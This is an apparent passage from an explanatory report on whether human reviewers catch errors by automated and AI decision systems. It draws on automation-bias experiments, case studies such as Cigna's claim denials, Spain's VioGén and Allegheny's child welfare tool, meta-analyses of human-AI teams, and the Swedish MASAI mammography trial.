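**Warnings.** Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every recommendation for half of the students, but this made no difference. A more specific warning worked better in a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models produced the scores.

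The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which helped. One likely reason the result differs from Skitka's is that "Verify" appeared on every message, while the traffic light marked which recommendations to doubt. But the traffic light makes the doctor's check partly dependent on another machine. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a wrong answer more convincing.

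In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. The second student shared the first's display and also had multiplication problems to do. The experiment therefore didn't test two reviewers who judge a case separately, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric matches.

Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with, in which case an employer couldn't produce the same result by assigning responsibility.

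### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies Bainbridge's warning about fading skills to AI, but offers no new data. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, for example, may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). The paper covers four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to help doctors find polyps. It compares colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it with those done without AI afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

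This drop would matter to patients if the AI caused it, but the study was observational. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, and it did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Patients may have differed between the periods, doctors may have become busier, or staff may have chosen different kinds of patients for examinations without AI. The study also can't separate lost skill from reduced effort by doctors used to having help. A stronger design would randomly assign AI to some doctors and later test all of them without it.

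The doctors may have lost skill, but the study measured how well they found growths on their own, not how well they caught the AI's errors. The two skills are probably related, since a doctor who can't see a growth can't notice that the AI has missed it. The dermatology figures also suggest this, because the doctors corrected the model only where they already had the right answer.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring an independent answer could help preserve diagnostic skill, but their experiment was too short to test this. The requirement didn't improve detection in their trial, and it would take more time.

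### How many errors people catch

| Experiment | Reviewers and task | Share of the machine's errors that reviewers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students, events the aid failed to announce | 59% |
| Skitka | Students, bad advice | 35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Radiologists, mammograms | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | Doctors, dermatology questions | 34% overall, 65% when the doctor was right at first |
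| Schlicker and colleagues | Doctors and students, heart sounds in the last block | 58%, where guessing gives 50% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Doctors, written cases | About 62%, an estimate |

Across whole groups of reviewers, the figures range from about 20% to about 60%. They come from different tasks, and guessing helps more on some than on others, so an average would mean little. Reviewers can do better. The dermatologists who saw no support for the model's wrong answer kept their own correct answer 92% of the time. But an organisation that assumes its reviewers catch nearly every error needs evidence from its own work.

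Reviewers notice more errors when they can judge the case without the machine and know enough to get it right. Competing tasks, a long run of correct outputs, and a plausible reason for the wrong answer all make errors easier to miss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

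A reviewer can be more likely to catch some errors than others in the same document. If Nevada's system cites the wrong law in a draft ruling, the referee can look up the citation in a minute or two. If the draft ignores a document that supports the worker's claim, the referee may have to read the whole file to find out.

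## Time, volume and authority in deployed systems

Even a skilled reviewer can't read a whole file in a few seconds. Suppose five reviewers work eight hours each on 10,000 outputs. They have 40 hours between them, or 14.4 seconds for each output. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking every output takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 people.

More generally, if *R* reviewers each work *H* hours on a system that produces *N* outputs, and they review a share *c* of them, the time for each reviewed output is:

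**t = R·H / (N·c)**

An organisation that can't hire more reviewers must therefore accept shorter checks or lower coverage, whether it handles insurance claims, benefits or military targets. If the five reviewers spend three minutes on each output, they can check only 800 of the 10,000, or 8%. If 500 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewers pick their 800 at random, they will see about 40 of the errors. The other roughly 460 will take effect without human review.

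Reviewers don't have to spend the same time on every output, so the average time per output can make a check look worse than it is. The five reviewers could glance at 9,500 outputs for two seconds each and still have more than four minutes for each of the other 500. This works only if a two-second glance is enough to identify the 500 that need closer review.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, has a system called PXDX that checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is one Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, reports that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

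According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes each, the same claims would have taken 15,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 45 doctors over the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

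Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care, but a rejected claim can still leave the patient with the bill.

The records show how fast the doctors worked but not how many denials were wrong. A doctor may not need much time to review a claim that clearly breaks a sound rule. But the list could not reflect what was in a patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although he was unlikely to have one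 without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. The other denials would stand whether or not they were correct. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a later letter to Cigna, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for denials of requests for approval before treatment. Because these were a different kind of denial, the figure doesn't measure PXDX's error rate.

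Cigna also made it easier for its doctors to agree with the system than to disagree. They could approve a batch of denials with a click, and each month they received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases. A doctor who read the files would have looked slow on it, though ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna punished slow doctors. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month, which takes 20 hours at the average speed. Reading one file in every 100 for three minutes would have added 30 hours.

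The savings depended on this speed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and later added it. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, ordinary denials of those 17,800 claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, more than the company expected to save.

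### How to read an override rate

Other records show how often staff change a system's output. From 2014, a computer system in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation. Researchers have suggested that staff rarely changed profiles because they lacked time, worried about their supervisors' reaction and believed the computer was objective. Poland dropped the system in 2019.

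Spain's police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. An officer fills in a form, and the system assigns a risk level that determines what police protection the woman receives. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, reports that officers keep the assigned level 95% of the time. The figure comes from a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data.

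Catalonia's prisons use the RisCanvi tool to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent offence. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* found that RisCanvi's results were changed in less than 5% of cases, and that the professionals who use it often don't fully understand how it works.

These rates look like evidence of rubber-stamping, but staff should seldom override an accurate system. If a person reviews every output, then in the notation used earlier the override rate is:

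**e·d·a + (1 − e)·f**

The first part counts the errors that reviewers correct, and the second counts the correct outputs that they spoil. Very different reviewers can produce the same total. In these three invented offices, staff override 5% of outputs:

| Office | System's error rate | Wrong outputs that staff correct | Correct outputs that staff spoil | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
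| A | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |

Staff in office A override every wrong output and no correct ones. Staff in office B miss three-quarters of the errors. Staff in office C override at random and nearly double the error rate. To tell the offices apart, an inspector needs to know how often staff override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones.

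VioGén's 95% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, describes a study of 7,147 complaints that researchers followed for about ten months. Police received a new report of violence in 14.3% of cases. VioGén had rated 79% of those at medium risk or higher and the other 21%, about 3% of all cases, at its two lowest levels. An officer with perfect foresight would have raised the level in those 3% of cases. By that standard, officers who change 5% of levels are not changing too few, though they may be changing the wrong ones.

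This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the system and the 5% includes changes between any two levels. Police protection also prevents some of the violence that the system predicts. In the same study, the rate of new reports was 13.6% with police protection and 38.7% in a group of 194 cases without it.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six police trials between June 2018 and February 2019 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and police operators judged each match before officers stopped anyone. The operators rejected 16 of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray analysed, or 38%, which seems vigilant. They accepted the other 26. Officers lost four of those people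 in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

Even if all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the operators caught at most 53% of the errors (16 of at least 30). An identity check corrected the other errors, but only after the police had stopped someone. These numbers are small and the technology has improved since, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate facial recognition is today.

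### An override that works in one direction

VioGén officers may raise a risk level if they see a danger that the form doesn't capture, but they may not lower one, so they can't correct a level that is too high, however much time they have. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the police protocol in force since 30 June 2025, keeps this rule, although it also states that the officer supervises and makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system.

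VioGén's designers had a good reason for the rule, since they would rather protect some women unnecessarily than leave a woman in danger unprotected. In the study of 7,147 complaints, where no new report followed, the system had rated about 65% of cases as medium risk or higher. Martínez Garay and her colleagues accept this many false alarms in police work because protecting a woman places few restrictions on the man she has accused. They would object if judges automatically used the same risk levels to justify measures such as pretrial detention.

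Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a Spanish case in which a woman reported her husband and asked for a protection order. VioGén rated her risk as low, but the officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated", then the lowest level, without making further enquiries. In September 2020 the court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect her properly.

Police officers shape the Viogén risk score before they see it, through their answers on the form. Two officers told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every question requires judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. Eticas's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* therefore understates officers' influence when it argues that police are leaving the decision about protection to an algorithm, on the grounds that they keep its result in 95% of cases.

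This also makes the officer a weaker check on the result. If they missed a sign of danger while filling in the form, the resulting low score will probably look right to them. Another officer, or the woman herself, might notice the omission, but only 35% of women in the Eticas audit knew their risk score.

Training could help officers ask better questions. The officers who spoke to Martínez Garay's team praised the ministry's courses but said there weren't enough places for everyone. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports criticism that few police have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely blindly on the software.

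By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million VioGén assessments for over 831,500 women. Yet the government had not published comprehensive data on how well the system works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

### When is a prediction wrong?

In 2022, VioGén, Spain's system for assessing domestic violence risk, rated Lobna Hemid at low risk in Madrid. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection, according to Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), which quotes The New York Times. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. About 14% of women whom the system rates at low risk go on to report further harm.

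The rating turned out to be terribly wrong, but that doesn't show whether the officers had enough information to reject it. Most women with the same rating do not report further harm. Reviewing the rating means predicting future violence, which a reviewer can't confirm from the file the way they can confirm that a document is missing.

People are often poor at predicting future harm. In a public record about a newer domestic abuse tool, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police acknowledge that an officer can't accurately assess the risk of future harm without a tool. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green asking why people who are bad at making predictions would be good at evaluating them. He adds that reviewers often have many cases and little time.

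A risk score may be wrong because the system used the wrong record, or none at all. A person who sees the right record can correct that error the same day, without waiting to find out whether the prediction came true.

### Why Allegheny's staff overrode wrong scores

A fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool let researchers study such errors in real decisions. For a time, some of the tool's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zero, so call screeners saw scores that were too high or too low, though most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 reports of suspected abuse or neglect from August 2016 to December 2017, comparing recalculated scores with the staff's decisions.

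If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher out of 20, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Staff then needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases with this label, and 43% of those that shouldn't have had it. The 34% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the rate for correctly labelled ones must be a little lower.

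Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about as likely to investigate a case that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

Social workers' findings on their visits support these decisions. Among investigated families in the same range of scores, they accepted more than half of those with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others. Overestimated scores had less clear effects. Staff investigated these cases much less often than others with the same displayed score only when that score was among the highest.

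Several things probably made the overrides possible:

- **Other evidence.** Staff heard the details of the call and could look up the family's records themselves. Those records were correct even when the tool had read them as zero.
- **Experience.** They had done the same job before the county introduced the tool, so they knew how to judge a case without a score.
- **Authority.** They could decide against the tool. For the highest scores they needed a supervisor's agreement, but the figures show that they often got it.

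De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these conditions from their analysis and from discussions with the county, but didn't test them separately. They also ask whether staff who join after the tool's introduction will do as well, and they are unsure whether explaining each score would have helped. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged staff from looking at the original records.

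The study also does not show that staff recognised the scores as wrong. A screener who hears about a serious threat to a child may order an investigation without thinking much about the score. The family benefits either way, but staff who correct individual cases without realising that the tool is broken won't report the fault, and it will affect later cases too. In Allegheny, staff apparently did not discover the fault from the scores.

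The overrides may also have been right more often for miscalculated scores than for scores in general. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) compared decisions made by staff using the Allegheny tool with the decisions the tool would have made alone. The tool alone was 4.5% more accurate in one analysis and 2% less accurate in another, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't say whether staff using the tool or the tool alone did better. The study of the fault is therefore good evidence that people can overrule a miscalculated score, but not that Allegheny's staff were right whenever they disagreed with the tool.

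### Judges who depart from risk scores

US judges have more authority than almost any other reviewer. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a score for some defendants to help them decide who can safely avoid prison. The scores had some influence, since defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But judges often departed from the scores, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using them reduced reoffending.

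The defendant's youth explained many of the departures. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may agree with the prediction. An auditor would be wrong to count that sentence as either a failure to follow the tool or a successful correction of it.

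Scores that help judges decide whom to detain before trial have had similar results. Supporters expected them to sharply and lastingly reduce the number of people incarcerated. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one study that found no effect and another that found a much smaller reduction than expected. They attribute this largely to differences in how far judges followed the recommendations.

The freedom to depart from a score can also increase racial disparity. In Kentucky, the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to receive risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two reasons from research by Alex Albright: judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparity grew in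 the Virginia courts that appeared to use the scores most.

An override rate for all defendants together would hide this. If a judge overrode 30% of low-risk scores for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, and there were equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 20%, the same as if the judge overrode 20% for both groups.

In child welfare, the evidence suggests the opposite. The extended analysis of Allegheny's decisions found that the tool alone would have produced a larger racial disparity than staff did when they used it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that showing staff a risk score reduced excess investigations of low-risk Black children. Its explanation is that, without a score, workers may have relied on stereotypes to judge a child's danger, and that a low score gave them a better basis for comparison.

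## Does adding a person improve the decision?

A person working with an AI can do better than the same person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people from the same pool classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice from an AI that was also right 73% of the time.

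| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +14 | +9 |
| Person with AI, compared with the AI alone | −4 | +17 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −4 | +9 |

The relevant comparison depends on the choice an organisation faces. If the law requires a doctor to read every scan, a hospital is choosing between a doctor alone and a doctor with AI, so it needs to compare those two. A company that is free to use staff, software or both needs to compare the combination with whichever of the two performs better alone.

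An agency that says a human in the loop makes its AI safer is claiming that the AI does less harm with the person than without, so it needs a comparison with the AI alone. That claim would be false for the hotel reviews, where adding people raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. A study that only compared people with and without the AI would have shown a 14-point improvement. The agency also has to count the errors it promised to prevent, which may be a small share of all errors.

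### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and reported enough data to calculate how much the results varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 reported qualifying experiments, 106 in all. Many of these tested several designs or used several measures, so the analysis covers 370 effects.

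To combine such different results, they used a standardised measure called Hedges' *g*:

**g ≈ (average result of people with AI − average result of the comparison) / standard deviation**

The full version includes a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means people with AI did worse than the comparison.

| People with AI, compared with | All 370 effects (95% confidence interval) | AI stronger alone (249 effects) | People stronger alone (121 effects) |
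|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.54 | 0.46 |

Some cells describe the same comparison but differ slightly, because the statistical model was fitted separately for each row.

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Adding a person to the AI greatly improved the results where people were stronger, but made them worse where the AI was stronger. The average gain over the AI alone combines these cases and could be due to chance.

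This is a problem for anyone offering human review as a safeguard. An organisation that adopts an AI because it outperforms the staff is in the situation where human involvement lowered performance on average. Review is much more likely to help if the organisation adopts an AI that is weaker than its staff to save money.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the results for hotel reviews and birds, but they didn't test it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are relevant to ordinary approval.

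The averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. In the comparison with the better of the person alone or the AI alone, nearly 98% of the variation came from real differences in the effects rather than chance. About 74% was between experiments, and another 24% between results from the same experiment. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people with AI beat the AI alone in 165 of 315 comparisons. Many participants were crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay and may have less knowledge and less at stake than a benefits official.

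Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is also slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers use the same results to pick the stronger one and to set the standard. If people and the AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher, and this makes the standard a little too high. The problem matters less when one is clearly better.

Wilson and colleagues conclude from the analysis that "improved models may actually lead to poorer outcomes", but the figures don't show that. Suppose engineers improved the hotel-review AI from 73% to 90%, and people using it improved from 69% to 80%. The loss from involving people would grow from 4 points to 10, but the decisions would still be better than before. In the experiments, people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were.

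### Deciding and creating

The type of task also mattered. When people chose between options or gave a number, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks might be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effects.

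Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a machine can do while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions.

Approving or rejecting a benefits claim is a decision, but editing an AI's draft ruling is partly creative. The experiment in the analysis closest to that kind of editing had people edit summaries written by an AI. On a seven-point quality scale, the AI's summaries scored 4.7, the edited ones 5.5, and those that people wrote by themselves 5.8. A claim that human review helps would therefore be true in this case, but people produced better summaries by writing them from scratch, although that probably takes longer.

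Two other experiments divided the work in advance and had better results. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. In the other, an AI classified the images it estimated it would judge more accurately than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. Three experiments are too few to establish a general rule, but in both successes people contributed what they were good at instead of approving a finished answer.

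### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the AI in that analysis was older technology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They found 1,955 effects in 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the second figure is −0.20.

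Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Researchers have therefore studied whether AI helps people much more often than they have measured what people add to AI.

Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in the later one people gained more from AI that explained its output. Dividing the work was also associated with better results. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they present these findings as ideas for future experiments.

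AI agents did nearly all the work, including finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an AI from another company check samples, and it agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions made after a full reading. The same three people designed both analyses, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result.

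### What an average can't show about rare harms

These analyses mostly measure average performance, which can rank reviewers in the wrong order if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 480 contain minor errors and 20 are disastrous. Two hypothetical reviewers check them:

| | Minor errors | Disasters | Total errors | Harm, if a disaster counts as 100 minor errors |
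|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 480 | 20 | 500 | 2,480 |
| Reviewer A | 530 | 5 | 535 | 1,030 |
| Reviewer B | 380 | 20 | 400 | 2,380 |

Reviewer A prevents 15 disasters but adds 50 minor errors, so accuracy falls even though harm drops by more than half. Reviewer B prevents no disasters but scores better in a study of accuracy.

Most experiments are also too small to include rare disastrous errors. Experiments in the 2024 analysis tested people on as few as 15 images and as many as 500. If a disastrous error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a random set of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none.

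Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping, even when the AI is more accurate on average. They recommend measures that weight errors by their severity. They also consider it appropriate in high-stakes work to compare people working with an AI to people working alone. That comparison can help decide whether to give doctors an AI, but it can't show whether the doctors make the AI safer.

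These averages therefore don't show whether people catch rare disasters, which is the question defenders of human review care about. Those defenders still need evidence that people do, and the planted-error experiments give little reason to assume it.

### Risk scores and discrimination

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores in two studies published in 2019. In *Disparate Interactions*, crowdworkers read short profiles of real US defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. Green and Chen knew what the defendants had done after release, so they could score both the participants' predictions and the algorithm's.

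The participants predicted more accurately with the algorithm than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate they or the algorithm had been.

The algorithm's advice led participants to raise their estimates of risk more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. This disparity arose from how people responded to the advice, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed it. Records of judges' decisions in Kentucky show something similar.

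In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan decisions and tested several ways of presenting the algorithm's advice. Some designs improved accuracy, but in every design participants relied on the algorithm no more when it was right than when it was wrong, and they still showed bias in how they used it.

The participants were members of the public, and judges may do better. Judges also have to decide what to do about a risk, not just predict it. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people combine their own predictions with a machine's than about how courts perform.

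*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still influenced them. Changing the AI therefore helped more than relying on the overseer to correct it. In interviews afterwards, the professionals said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

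Even a well-meaning reviewer may struggle to see discrimination in individual cases. If an AI accepts 50% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women, each rejection may look defensible. Someone has to compare many decisions to see the pattern, and a reviewer who approves them one at a time isn't doing that.

### Why good information may not help

Radiologists have more expertise than crowdworkers and often have information about a patient that an AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether radiologists could combine their own knowledge with an AI's predictions. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that had only the image, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

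The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved the diagnoses, but uncertain ones made them worse.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the information correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two.

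An invented example shows why the overlap matters. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI then flags the X-ray, and its flags are six times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the flag were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 24 to 9, or 73%.

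But the AI may have reacted to the same shadow. Suppose, among patients with such a shadow, the AI flags those with pneumonia only 1.5 times as often as those without it. The correct odds are then 6 to 9, a 40% chance of pneumonia. A radiologist who treats the flag as an independent second opinion counts the shadow twice and becomes far too confident.

A reviewer can therefore be skilled, attentive and well informed and still combine the evidence badly. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address one mistake but could make the other worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, the best system would give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with the AI's advice. That would improve diagnoses on average, but the AI alone would read some patients' images.

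### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out breast screening and colonoscopy because researchers have tested the combination in randomised trials of both. The largest of the breast screening trials is Sweden's MASAI, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

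In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without AI, which is normal practice in Europe. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened next:

1. One radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
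2. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without these marks.
3. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1%. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
4. Radiologists made the final decision in every case, and could refer difficult ones to a meeting of two colleagues.

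The main results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
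| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and took 44% fewer readings with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. But most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer.

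Interval cancers are a better test. These are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The trial therefore shows that radiologists can do far fewer readings with AI without a large rise in missed cancers, but not that they miss fewer.

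MASAI resembles ordinary approval of an AI's output in some ways. A person sees the AI's assessment and makes the final decision, and 92% of the mammograms in an early analysis were read by only one radiologist. That radiologist usually knew that the AI had rated the risk as low, which could have encouraged a careless reading.

Lång and colleagues showed the scores because they hoped to make use of this bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The results are consistent with that, though the researchers warn that radiologists might come to rely too much on the AI.

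In other ways the trial was very different from approving outputs:

- **The radiologists did the task themselves.** They read the original images, while an official who signs a draft ruling may read only the draft.
- **The AI directed their attention.** In the early analysis, radiologists found one cancer in about every 5,000 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, and one in every 14 with a score of 10. A second radiologist read only the group where cancer was common.
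- **They were experienced.** Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year.
- **They could learn from the results.** Further tests showed whether the women they recalled had cancer. Most people who review benefits decisions never get such clear feedback.

The trial covered one Swedish screening programme, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so other programmes may get different results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two other studies in which AI raised cancer detection by 17% and 18%, but neither was randomised.

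MASAI also had no group in which the AI decided alone. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it can't show how much the radiologists reduced the risk from the AI.

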